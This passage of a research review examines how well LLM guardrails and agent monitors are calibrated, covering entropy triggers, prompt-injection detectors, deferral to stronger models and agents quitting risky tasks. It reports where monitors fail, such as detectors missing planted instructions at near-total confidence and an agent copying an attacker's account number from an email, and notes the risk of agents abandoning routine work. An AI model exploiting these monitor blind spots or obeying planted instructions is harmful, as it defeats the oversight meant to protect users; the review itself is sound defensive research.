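Mou and colleagues suggest that the higher entropy in TS-Guard's reasoning encourages exploration and so makes its judgments more reliable. The comparison can't establish this, because the two guardrails differ in several other ways. TS-Guard's training data included 1,520 tool calls from three of the ten ASB domains, and ASB-Traj consists of calls from the other seven. ShieldAgent was trained to judge complete runs, but the test requires judging single steps. TS-Guard was also trained by reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for judging the request, the link to an attack and the safety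 of the call. Familiarity with ASB can't explain the whole difference, since TS-Guard also led by 27 points on AgentDojo-Traj, which contributed no training data. But the training method and the single-step format could explain that lead even if entropy had no effect.

The case that entropy helps is stronger for training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate labelled examples, reduced the entropy of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.74 to 0.61. Reinforcement learning after this step generalised less well than reinforcement learning alone, and Mou and colleagues suggest the loss of diversity as one reason. This is plausible because GRPO, their reinforcement learning method, learns from differences in reward within a group of outputs, so it learns nothing when every output reaches the same verdicts. A deployed guardrail, however, normally writes one analysis per call, so there are no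 alternatives to compare.

Researchers could test the claim properly by training copies of TS-Guard on the same data with different entropy bonuses. When Jin and colleagues did something similar in mathematics, entropy had little effect on average accuracy.

A calibration test is also needed to judge whether TS-Guard's low entropy at the verdict is justified, and Mou and colleagues do not report one. TS-Guard's accuracy was 95.0% on ASB-Traj, 91.7% on AgentDojo-Traj and 84.8% on AgentHarm-Traj. If its verdicts averaged 99% confidence on all three, it would be overconfident by about 4, 7 and 14 percentage points.

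### Verdicts that follow written reasoning

There is reason to expect such overconfidence. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three sizes of Qwen3 to judge whether prompts are safe, using 500 examples from OpenAI's moderation dataset. One version learned by supervised fine-tuning to give its verdict directly. Another learned by GRPO and reasoned in writing first. XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that look alike, served as unfamiliar data. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

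| Training | Accuracy, OpenAI data (%) | ECE | Accuracy, XSTest (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | 0.173 | 83.6 | 0.155 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 88.1 | 0.039 | 86.8 | 0.068 |
| GRPO | 88.8 | 0.107 | 86.2 | 0.135 |

If the calibration errors all come from overconfidence, the average confidence equals the accuracy plus the ECE. On the OpenAI data, this is about 99% before training and 99.5% after GRPO. The model became more accurate, but its confidence was close to 100% both times, so its ECE was close to its error rate. A verdict at 99.5% confidence has an entropy of 0.03 nats, from which an operator could learn almost nothing about which verdicts were wrong.

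Yaldiz and colleagues explain this as in the example of the 60% and 40% analyses above. The model's reasoning has already settled the verdict by the time the model writes it, so the verdict token only repeats the conclusion. They sampled 64 responses to each question from the untrained models and concluded that there were no well-calibrated responses for reinforcement learning to strengthen. They therefore added a term to the training that directly adjusts the verdict token's probability, which lowered ECE by up to 9 points at about the same accuracy.

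The table compares a model that answers directly with one that reasons, so it doesn't separate the effect of GRPO from that of reasoning. TS-Guard combines GRPO with reasoning, so one would expect its final token to have a probability near 1 whether or not the verdict is right.

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model more predictable in its wording but less certain in its verdict, so the two studies' results are compatible. Mou and colleagues measured the diversity of the output and found lower entropy after fine-tuning, while Yaldiz and colleagues measured a single verdict token and found less extreme confidence.

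### The first broad study of calibration

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues published the first broad study of guardrail calibration, covering nine open models and 12 datasets. Six models, including three versions of Llama Guard and the Allen Institute's WildGuard, judged both prompts and responses, while the other three judged only responses. Several models gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. Even the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge).

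Calibration also depended on which model had written the response. When classifying responses to jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard 2 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.8% for responses from Qwen and 39.4% for those from Zephyr.

In the most quoted result, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9% on the jailbreak prompts themselves. Good classification therefore does not guarantee good calibration, but the result is weak evidence of overconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the error rate. Under the published formula, at least 21 of the 34.9 points therefore come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. That may seem unlikely for a model whose confidence is usually so high, and the two figures may not come from the same calculation.

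Liu and colleagues then tried three corrections that need no retraining:

- Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, which they fitted on XSTest and applied to every other dataset.
- Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by the probability the guardrail gives that label when the input is blank.
- Batch calibration estimates the same kind of bias from a batch of unlabelled inputs.

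Contextual calibration can change verdicts as well as confidence. Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe. If it gives another prompt 80%, calibration divides that prompt's "safe" and "unsafe" probabilities by the blank prompt's and rescales the results to sum to 100%. The probability of "safe" falls to 30%, so the verdict becomes "unsafe".

Contextual calibration worked best for most models on prompts, while temperature scaling was generally more useful on responses. The gains were small and uneven. Contextual calibration lowered Llama Guard 2's average ECE on prompts from 22.9% to 20.0%, but raised its ECE on the OpenAI data from 13.7% to 39.4%. It also raised WildGuard's average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%.

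Temperature scaling can do much better when the labelled examples resemble the test data. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, fitted one temperature for each of six general-purpose models on half of a pool of moderation examples and tested it on the other half. This reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, which shows how overconfident the models were. At a temperature of 9, a logit gap of 4 between the labels gives 61% confidence instead of 98%.

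### Newer guardrails

Hu also compared the general models with four dedicated guardrails on the same examples. The guardrails had an average ECE of 0.13 where their training data did not directly overlap with the test, compared with 0.205 for the general models. They also raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. A better-calibrated model can therefore still let through much of the harmful content. Among the five general models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 0.127, and missed 54% of the harmful items.

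Newer guardrails aren't consistently better calibrated than older ones. The next table gives averages from Lek and colleagues, who tested prompts and responses but not tool calls. Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label, so confident mistakes count heavily. The ranking score is the area under the precision-recall curve, out of 100.

| Guardrail | ECE | Log loss | Ranking score | Harmless prompts passed (%) |
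|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.47 | 87.3 | 94.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 1.69 | 84.1 | 93.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.48 | 92.7 | 77.0 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.126 | 0.50 | 90.6 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.48 | 94.1 | 80.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.33 | 92.7 | 87.9 |

Llama Guard 4 had a higher ECE than its predecessor and a far higher log loss. Its log loss was higher than the 0.69 that a guardrail would get by reporting 50% on every input. Its ECE looks ordinary because ECE penalizes a mistake at 99.99% confidence only slightly more than one at 99%.

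Part of the problem may be that a short phrase can settle the verdict. Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to the guardrails a tenth at a time and found that confidence often jumped from low to nearly certain when an unsafe-looking fragment appeared, such as a mention of credit card details. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, does not read its confidence from a verdict token. It hides parts of the text and compares how well it can fill them in when told that the text is unsafe and when told that it is safe:

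s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

The probability of "unsafe" is then 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). Confidence builds up from evidence across the text, and in the experiment it rose more gradually. When Lek and colleagues had the same trained model predict a verdict token instead, it classified less accurately. They don't report that version's calibration, so something other than the scoring method may explain LLaDA-Guard's low ECE.

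### Confidence on missed prompt injections

For agents, the more relevant test is whether a detector recognises instructions planted in a document. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three small detectors, ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. For each, Biswas chose the threshold that would flag 1% of harmless prompts on a standard benchmark, then kept it fixed for other kinds of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. Wherever there were at least ten misses, the detectors' average confidence that the missed attacks were safe was at least 99%.

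That last figure is less surprising given the thresholds, which were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. The guardrail necessarily gave any attack it missed at least a 97% probability of being safe. With the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model, every missed attack had a verdict entropy below 0.03 nats, but so did 99% of the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. Sending high-entropy verdicts to a person would therefore not have caught those attacks.

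Biswas also shows how expected calibration error (ECE) can hide the problem. On documents containing planted scams or misinformation, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model had an ECE of only 0.062. On the attacks alone, the error was 0.907, because the model gave the average attack only a 9% probability of being an attack. Even a perfectly calibrated detector can have a high error on attacks alone. Attacks made up about 7% of this set, so a detector that reported 7% for every document would be perfectly calibrated overall but have an error of 0.93 on the attacks. However, a detector that reported zero for every document would have an ECE of only about 0.07, so 0.062 is no evidence that Prompt-Guard-2's scores are useful.

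Biswas then asked Qwen2.5-7B whether each input contained an injection and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For planted instructions that change what the model does without adding harmful content, this judge ranked the inputs well, with an AUROC of 0.909. But it missed 80.5% of the attacks because the threshold fixed on the first benchmark was wrong for these inputs.

### Estimating risk from the first ten tokens

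A different approach is to learn what the guarded model's own probabilities imply about risk. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, trained a guardrail to predict, from the first few tokens of a response, the chance that the complete response will be unsafe. They build its training target by sampling:

1. The guarded model writes the first k tokens of its response to a prompt, with k between 5 and 15.
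2. From that point it writes 16 different continuations of up to 512 tokens each.
3. A separate judge model labels each complete response as safe or unsafe.
4. The share labelled unsafe becomes the target, so 4 unsafe responses out of 16 give a risk of 0.25.

As input, ProbGuard receives the prompt and a summary of the model's next-token distribution at each of the k steps. The software takes the 50 most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and looks up an embedding for each. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token's meaning and use. The summary of step i is the weighted average

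z_i = Σ_j p_ij e_ij

where p_ij is the rescaled probability of candidate j and e_ij is its embedding. Because models divide text into tokens differently, the software first converts each candidate to text and then into ProbGuard's own tokens. ProbGuard, which is itself a fine-tuned Qwen3 model, turns the prompt and these averages into a probability, and training brings that probability closer to the target.

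This differs from a threshold on entropy because the embeddings preserve which tokens are likely. Suppose a response to a harmful request begins with "Sure" with probability 0.9 and "Sorry" with probability 0.1. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the entropy at 0.33 nats but changes z_i greatly, so ProbGuard can learn to assign a high risk to the first case and a low risk to the second. It can also learn that a concentrated distribution indicates low risk after one prompt and high risk after another.

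Huang and colleagues trained it on 3,000 harmful prompts from three datasets and tested it on 1,000 other prompts from each. The table shows its results after ten tokens alongside the best score among 13 other methods in each case.

| Guarded model | Prompts | Brier, ProbGuard | Brier, best other | ECE, ProbGuard | ECE, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | PKU | 0.014 | 0.115 | 0.025 | 0.098 |
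| Qwen3-8B | WildGuard | 0.022 | 0.117 | 0.026 | 0.100 |
| Qwen3-8B | SEval | 0.056 | 0.211 | 0.054 | 0.119 |
| Llama3-8B | PKU | 0.023 | 0.088 | 0.028 | 0.108 |
| Llama3-8B | WildGuard | 0.033 | 0.084 | 0.047 | 0.124 |
| Llama3-8B | SEval | 0.069 | 0.134 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Gemma2-9B | PKU | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Gemma2-9B | WildGuard | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| Gemma2-9B | SEval | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.060 |

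ProbGuard had the best Brier score in all nine cases and the best ECE in eight. These Brier scores are not comparable with those of ordinary guardrails, because the target is a share of 16 samples instead of a single outcome. If the true risk is 0.5, a perfect forecast scores 0.25 against single outcomes but about 0.016 against such shares. Most of the other methods were also at a disadvantage, because their developers built them to classify text, not to forecast how a response will continue. The same judge labelled the training and test responses, so ProbGuard would learn the judge's mistakes and the test would not count them as errors. In one dataset, the judge agreed with the human-made labels 94.3% of the time.

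The token probability distribution may contribute little to ProbGuard's estimates. When Huang and colleagues gave ProbGuard only the tokens the model had written, without the alternatives, its Brier score on the PKU prompts rose from 0.014 to 0.016 for Qwen3 and from 0.023 to 0.029 for Llama3. For Qwen3 and Gemma2, ECE was slightly better with the tokens alone. Most of the information about risk therefore seems to lie in the prompt and the opening words rather than in how the model spreads probability across tokens.

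### Unfamiliar data

All of ProbGuard's calibration results come from prompts drawn from the same three sources as its training data. Huang and colleagues used two other sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, to test whether it could stop jailbreaks of Qwen3-8B after ten tokens. Average attack success fell from 53.8% to 0.8% on AdvBench and from 37.8% to 0.7% on HarmBench. This suggests that ProbGuard still detects risky responses to new prompts, but they do not report its calibration on these prompts or how many harmless responses it would stop at the same threshold. They also tested only written answers, and the first ten tokens of an agent's reasoning may reveal little about a tool call that comes much later.

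In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained models to predict whether a guardrail's verdict is right, given the input and the verdict. They used 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text. To test the models on new kinds of data, they held out each dataset in turn and trained on the rest. They repeated this for three guardrails, whose verdicts were right only 58% to 69% of the time on average.

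The most accurate predictors used GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt, but they gave only yes-or-no answers. Among the predictors that gave probabilities, a fine-tuned version of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, had the highest AUROC, 0.78, for the verdicts of GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an open guardrail from OpenAI. Its ECE was 0.206, the lowest of any reported combination. The predictor therefore distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well on unfamiliar data, but its probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average.

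The ranking is still useful. Faulkner and colleagues could accept the 37.5% to 52% of verdicts with the highest predicted chance of being right, depending on the guardrail, with an error rate of 15%. But they used the correct labels for the new data to set the cut-offs. An operator without such labels would know which verdicts to check first, but not how many to check before the rest were safe to accept.

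## Whether acting on entropy makes agents safer

An operator who knows which decisions look least reliable still has to do something about them. The software could ask a person, pass the step to a stronger model, warn the agent or end the run, but any of these can spoil a run that was going well. A useful monitor has to identify when intervening would improve the result, which is harder than predicting failure.

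Lin and colleagues express the difference with a quantity called the intervention advantage, which they adopt from earlier work:

A = E[U | intervene] − E[U | continue]

Here U is the value of the final outcome, and both averages are conditional on the run so far. Two runs with the same chance of failure can have very different advantages. Stopping the agent is worth much more when it might email the wrong person than when it might open the wrong file, because only the second mistake is easy to undo.

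Entropy can at best indicate how likely failure is, not whether an intervention would work. TS-Flow and SafeRemind both reduced harmful outputs by inserting text. However, TS-Flow used a guardrail to decide when to insert it, and SafeRemind's rule of inserting text when entropy was low was no safer than inserting it when entropy was high, using the same threshold.

### Handing uncertain steps to a larger model

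Deferral means passing a decision to a person or a stronger model when uncertainty crosses a threshold. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, tested it with agents that use a cheap model by default and an expensive one when needed:

1. The small model writes its reasoning and then, in a separate call, picks an action from a list of available commands.
2. The software computes an uncertainty score from the tokens of that action.
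3. If the score is no higher than the threshold, the agent takes the action.
4. Otherwise the large model reasons from scratch and chooses an action, which the agent takes without further checks.

They compared three scores: the sum of the action's token surprises, which they call sequence probability; the average of those surprises, which they call perplexity; and mean token entropy. Perplexity usually means e raised to the average surprise, which gives the same ranking. Ye and colleagues tested the first two scores on function calls.

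To see which score detected mistakes best, Piatrashyn and colleagues ran Qwen3-80B on 100 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. GPT-5.2 judged 856 of the 2,411 steps to be wrong, for example because the agent searched the same place again. These are the AUROCs:

| Score | Computed on the action | Computed on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Sequence probability | 0.704 | 0.682 |
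| Perplexity | 0.684 | 0.616 |

Mean token entropy over the action was best at detecting wrong actions, slightly ahead of sequence probability. Semantic entropy reached only 0.665. But when the scores were used to choose which steps to defer, perplexity generally gave the highest success rate, despite being the weakest of the three at detecting wrong actions. The next table shows the results for 400 ALFWorld tasks with GPT-5.2 as the large model.

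| Agent | Tasks completed (%) | Calls to GPT-5.2 | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3 | 0 | 9.22 |
| Deferral at random | 77.0 | 1,487 | 14.15 |
| Deferral by perplexity | 80.8 | 1,447 | 16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3 | 9,898 | about 45 |

Deferral by perplexity matched GPT-5.2 with about 15% of the calls and a little over a third of the cost, but random deferral achieved about 70% of the improvement. The remaining 3.8-point difference could be due to chance, since the two success rates have standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.6 points. However, Piatrashyn and colleagues report an advantage over random deferral for every pair of models.

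Mean token entropy looked weaker as a trigger for deferral on MiniGrid, a grid world in which the agent fetches a key and opens a door. With the same two models, deferring by entropy raised success from 85.5% to 93.0%, the same as deferring at random, while deferring by perplexity raised it to 95.0%. But random deferral used more calls (892) than entropy (765) or perplexity (697).

Random deferral spread its calls evenly over a run, while uncertainty-based deferral on ALFWorld concentrated them late, when the small model was already well into a failing attempt. Some of the advantage of uncertainty-based deferral might therefore come from the timing of the calls rather than from entropy. Comparing it with a random rule that made the same number of calls at each stage of a run would separate the two effects.

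The number of deferrals was also hard to predict from the threshold. Piatrashyn and colleagues chose thresholds that would have produced an average of five deferrals per run when the small model worked alone. With GPT-5.2 helping, perplexity triggered only about 3.6, because each good action from the larger model changed the rest of the run.

The main safety weakness of this rule is that it misses errors the agent makes confidently. An agent that copies an attacker's account number from an email with near-zero entropy would never trigger it. Even if the software deferred the payment, the larger model would read the same email and might copy the same number. *ReDAct* does not test this, because its tasks involve neither attackers nor harmful requests.

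### Why a good failure predictor can be a poor trigger

*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of intervening at every step of a run except the last. The agents used Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B in ALFWorld, in the simulated online shop WebShop, and in AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate everyday apps.

For each of 1,864 runs, the researchers returned to each step, inserted a message and let the agent continue to the end. They did this with four kinds of message: the agent's own reflection on its progress, a critic's feedback, an action chosen by a stronger model, and advice based on notes about earlier failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings. They measured the effect of each message as the final score with it minus the final score without it.

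On AppWorld, a classifier that used 14 uncertainty scores from completed runs predicted failure with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. But intervening at a random step of a successful run reduced the run's score by an average of up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A monitor whose alarms are mostly correct can still lower an agent's success rate. Suppose 65 of 100 runs would succeed without intervention, and the monitor flags 20 of the 35 failures and 15 of the successes. If intervening rescues a fifth of the flagged failures and ruins a third of the flagged successes, the agent gains four runs and loses five, leaving 64 successes instead of 65.

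The scores that best identified failing runs were not the best for choosing the step at which to help. The rank correlation between scores' performance on the two tasks was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. The most useful score for choosing a step was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its step was correct, but its median rank correlation with the benefit of the notes-based advice was only 0.15. It also predicted failure poorly, with an AUROC of 0.44 for Qwen.

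Locating the agent's mistake doesn't show where to intervene either. In runs that an intervention could rescue, the first step judged wrong was usually in the last third of the run, but intervening helped most in the middle. The agent may have made the choices that led to the mistake several steps before it became visible.

Whether it is better to intervene above or below an entropy threshold can also depend on the kind of help. In a comparison of notes-based advice and help from a stronger model, higher token entropy in Gemma went with more benefit from one and less from the other.

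Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor on the measured effects of intervening. Their method, Value of Steering (VoS), uses all 14 scores and the step number to predict how much the notes-based advice would help at each step. It intervenes if the predicted benefit exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on training runs so that VoS would disturb only a chosen share, between 5% and 30%, of the successful ones.

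The next table shows each benchmark's own score, as a percentage, when the monitor had to decide during the run. The entropy trigger comes from an earlier method, DS-MCM, and fires when the entropy of a step's reasoning differs from its usual level in successful runs.

| Benchmark and agent | No intervention | Entropy trigger | ReDAct's perplexity trigger | VoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 71.2 | 69.4 | 73.6 |
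| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 64.7 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 77.4 | 76.1 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 62.3 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 67.5 | 68.6 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 65.6 |

The entropy and perplexity triggers helped in five of the six cases but made Qwen slightly worse on AppWorld. VoS helped in all six and in six further tests where it could rewind a completed run, with an average improvement of 7.8 points across the 12 tests.

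Some of this improvement did not come from the advice, because restarting a run from the same step without any message can also change the outcome. With rewinding allowed, VoS raised Gemma's ALFWorld score by 10.7 points, but only 5.0 points remained after the researchers subtracted the effect of restarting alone. The comparison is also a limited test of ReDAct, because each method could intervene only once and ReDAct normally allows several deferrals per run.

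VoS needs the results of thousands of interventions for each new agent, benchmark and kind of help. Collecting these results for actions such as payments requires a simulator that can undo the actions. Li and colleagues measured task success, so a safety version would also need to record how each intervention changed the amount of harm.

### Confidence in each step and in the whole run

A monitor can be well calibrated on each step and still give the wrong impression of a whole run. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, all ten will be right in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰). Without independence, the figure can be anywhere from 50%, if no run contains more than one error, to 95%, if the steps always succeed or fail together.

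For two steps with success probabilities p_1 and p_2 and correlation ρ, Lin and colleagues give the exact relation:

P(both right) = p_1 p_2 + ρ √(p_1(1 − p_1) p_2(1 − p_2))

If both probabilities are 95%, the joint probability is 90.3% under independence and 92.6% with a correlation of 0.5. Positive correlation is likely in an agent because each step builds on the ones before it.

Lin and colleagues could measure this in ALFWorld because it includes a planner that can calculate how far the agent is from its goal. They counted a step as right if it didn't increase that distance. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49.0% chance that all 20 were right, but the true figure was 62.2%. Over 50 steps, the product was 13.9% and the true figure was 27.4%.

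These products use measured success rates. Multiplying a model's stated confidences can produce the opposite error, because overconfidence builds up with each factor. In chains of four separate questions, Lin and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. The product rule also assumes that one wrong step makes the whole run fail, which is untrue when an agent can go back and correct the step.

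One proposal is to test forecasts of the whole run directly. At each step, called a checkpoint, the agent states the probability that it will complete the task. The software pairs each forecast with the run's outcome and calculates an ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) over all the pairs, called the trajectory-checkpoint ECE, or TC-ECE. Because forecasts from the same run share an outcome, the error bars have to come from resampling whole runs.

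Lin and colleagues tested four models. Two answered 300 questions that required several lookups, with a limit of six steps, and two did ALFWorld tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. The gaps below are the average forecast minus the success rate, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Model | Task | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Questions | −10 | +29 |
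| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Questions | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | +30 | +83 |

All four models were heavily overconfident late in their runs, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. In ALFWorld, successful runs tend to finish early, so runs still going near the limit are mostly failures. The models did not lower their forecasts enough to account for this.

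Pooling forecasts from all the checkpoints hides how their errors change from step to step. Qwen2.5-32B's TC-ECE of 0.125 combined forecasts that were 17 points too low at the first step with forecasts that were 32 points too high at the sixth. Fitting a correction to the pooled forecasts reduced TC-ECE to 0.028 but barely changed the gaps at late steps, so an operator who saw only the corrected figure would trust the agent most where its forecasts were worst.

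Stated confidence was also sometimes less informative than a step counter. For Qwen3.5-9B, the forecasts separated successful from failed runs with an AUROC of 0.533, while a model that knew only the step number scored 0.755. At the first wrong step in a run, the two ALFWorld agents stated an average confidence of about 85% in their action, but only 8% to 10% of those runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues studied confidence stated in words, so entropy might do better, but it should also have to beat the step counter.

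### Uncertain actions and unreliable information

An agent can be sure what to do with a piece of information that is itself doubtful. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, separate these with the chain rule for entropy:

U(run) = U(request) + Σ_i [U(A_i | history) + U(O_i | A_i, state)]

A_i is the agent's i-th action, and O_i is the observation that follows, such as a database record or a user's reply. The action term describes how undecided the agent is, and the observation term describes how unpredictable the user or tool is.

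In the invoice attack, the action term can be close to zero because the email names an account and the agent intends to pay it. The doubt is about whether the email can be trusted. Using a more capable model wouldn't remove that doubt, but checking the account number with the supplier could. Token-level entropy over the agent's output covers only the action term, so a trigger based on it can miss the attack.

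The observation term is hard to measure because nobody knows the true probabilities of what a user or tool will return. Oh and colleagues tried using the agent's own model to predict a simulated user's messages, but the model's uncertainty differed greatly from that of the model playing the user. Xu and colleagues take a similar approach to measuring surprise in tool results. Oh and colleagues' framework does not cover deliberately deceptive observations, the central problem in prompt injection.

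They also tested how well average token entropy over a whole run predicted failure in simulated customer service:

| Agent | Retail tasks, AUROC | Telecom tasks, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.580 | 0.611 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.468 | 0.664 |

All four results are weak, and Kimi's retail score is slightly worse than guessing. In the telecom tasks, action uncertainty fell more sharply near the end of failed runs than near the end of successful ones. This resembles the pattern Mou and colleagues call overconfident, though here failure meant an unfinished customer request. Oh and colleagues conclude that averaging entropy over a run is too simple, because an agent can reduce its uncertainty by asking questions and looking things up.

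### Agents that stop when unsure

If an agent can recognise doubtful situations by itself, the simplest intervention is to let it stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 144 simulated tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which harmless but incomplete instructions can lead to serious mistakes. In one example, a user asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

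Twelve models each received three versions of the instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, another said the agent could quit whenever it wanted, and the most detailed required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. Another language model then scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

With the detailed instructions, safety rose by an average of 0.39 points and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Merely permitting the agent to quit raised safety by 0.17. The table shows five of the models before and after adding the detailed instructions.

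| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 → 1.15 | 1.07 → 1.13 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 → 0.42 | 0.77 → 0.86 | 8 |

The six proprietary models gained an average of 0.64 in safety, and the open ones about 0.15. GPT-5, the newest model tested, was the safest to begin with and had less room to improve.

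The loss of helpfulness was small partly because of how it was scored. An agent that quit a risky, ambiguous task to ask for clarification could receive 2 out of 3 for helpfulness, more than most models averaged without quitting. That score is reasonable for the Bitcoin request, where asking is the best response. But every task in the benchmark was designed to be risky, so the results don't show how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon routine work.

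Quitting also did not depend on a measured uncertainty score. Bonagiri and colleagues describe it as a behavioural sign of uncertainty, but the instructions told agents to consider both missing information and possible harm. An agent could be sure of its next action and still quit because the action was irreversible. In the Bitcoin example, the agent that only had permission to quit wrote that the two addresses were ambiguous, then sent the money to the first one. It needed a rule for what to do when it noticed such ambiguity.

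### Inserting doubt into a model's reasoning

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) separated a model's ability to notice its errors from its ability to correct them. Four open models solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they stated their confidence in that step and in the whole solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each faulty solution, which gave 2,017 errors to study.

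The models' confidence barely reflected the errors. At the first error, their average confidence in the solution so far was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence separated sound steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.561, where 0.5 is chance.

Theron next cut solutions off just after the first error, replaced both stated confidences with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. He did the same after correct steps to measure the harm done by a false alarm. Only the confidence numbers differed between the two versions, so they caused any difference in the results. The table shows the percentage of solutions that reached the right final answer.

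| Model | Wrong step, 95% stated | Wrong step, 10% stated | Sound step, 95% stated | Sound step, 10% stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

Expressing doubt helped every model to recover from errors and damaged correct reasoning in every model. A monitor that inserts doubt therefore needs to be right often enough for the gains to exceed the losses. Theron calculates the break-even precision, the share of alarms that must be real:

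π* = Δ_clean / (Δ_error + Δ_clean)

Δ_error is the improvement after wrong steps, and Δ_clean is the loss after sound ones. The ratio is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, for Llama, 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral.

The formula gives equal weight to rescuing an answer and spoiling one, but the designer of a safety monitor may have good reason to weight them differently. If preventing one harmful payment were worth leaving 20 tasks unfinished, the same improvement and loss as Llama's would give a break-even precision of about 6%. Low precision can therefore be acceptable for rare, irreversible actions if the intervention prevents some of the harm.

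Explicit criticism usually worked better than a low stated confidence. Llama recovered 35.2% of the time when the inserted text was a warning that the step seemed to contain an error, compared with 20.8% when it was a confidence of 10%. This shows that a model may need help finding an error that it can sometimes repair. But the experiment used small models on mathematics problems, and the doubt was written in words and numbers, so it doesn't show what a change in token-level entropy would do.

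### A trial that would isolate entropy

A fair test of entropy as a trigger would keep the intervention the same and vary only the rule that decides when to use it. Each time a rule fired, the software would hold back the proposed tool call, insert the same fixed warning and let the agent choose again. The trial would compare four rules, along with runs that had no intervention:

- The tool call has low entropy.
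- The tool call has high entropy.
- The software selects the call at random.
- A harm classifier gives the call a high probability of being harmful.

All four rules should intervene equally often, for example on 5% of proposed calls, with thresholds set on separate tasks. Otherwise a looser rule could appear better just because it inserted more warnings, as happened when Kim and colleagues varied SafeRemind's threshold. The rates should match across all runs combined rather than within each run, because a good rule should intervene more often in runs that contain an attack. The random rule should also match the timing of the entropy rules, which may intervene mainly late in a run.

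The tasks would include ordinary requests, harmful requests and planted instructions, in the same proportions for every rule. Researchers would count the harmful calls that ran, the legitimate tasks the agent completed, and the harmless requests it refused. They would also choose the entropy measure in advance, preferably one that uses only the tokens that determine what the call does.

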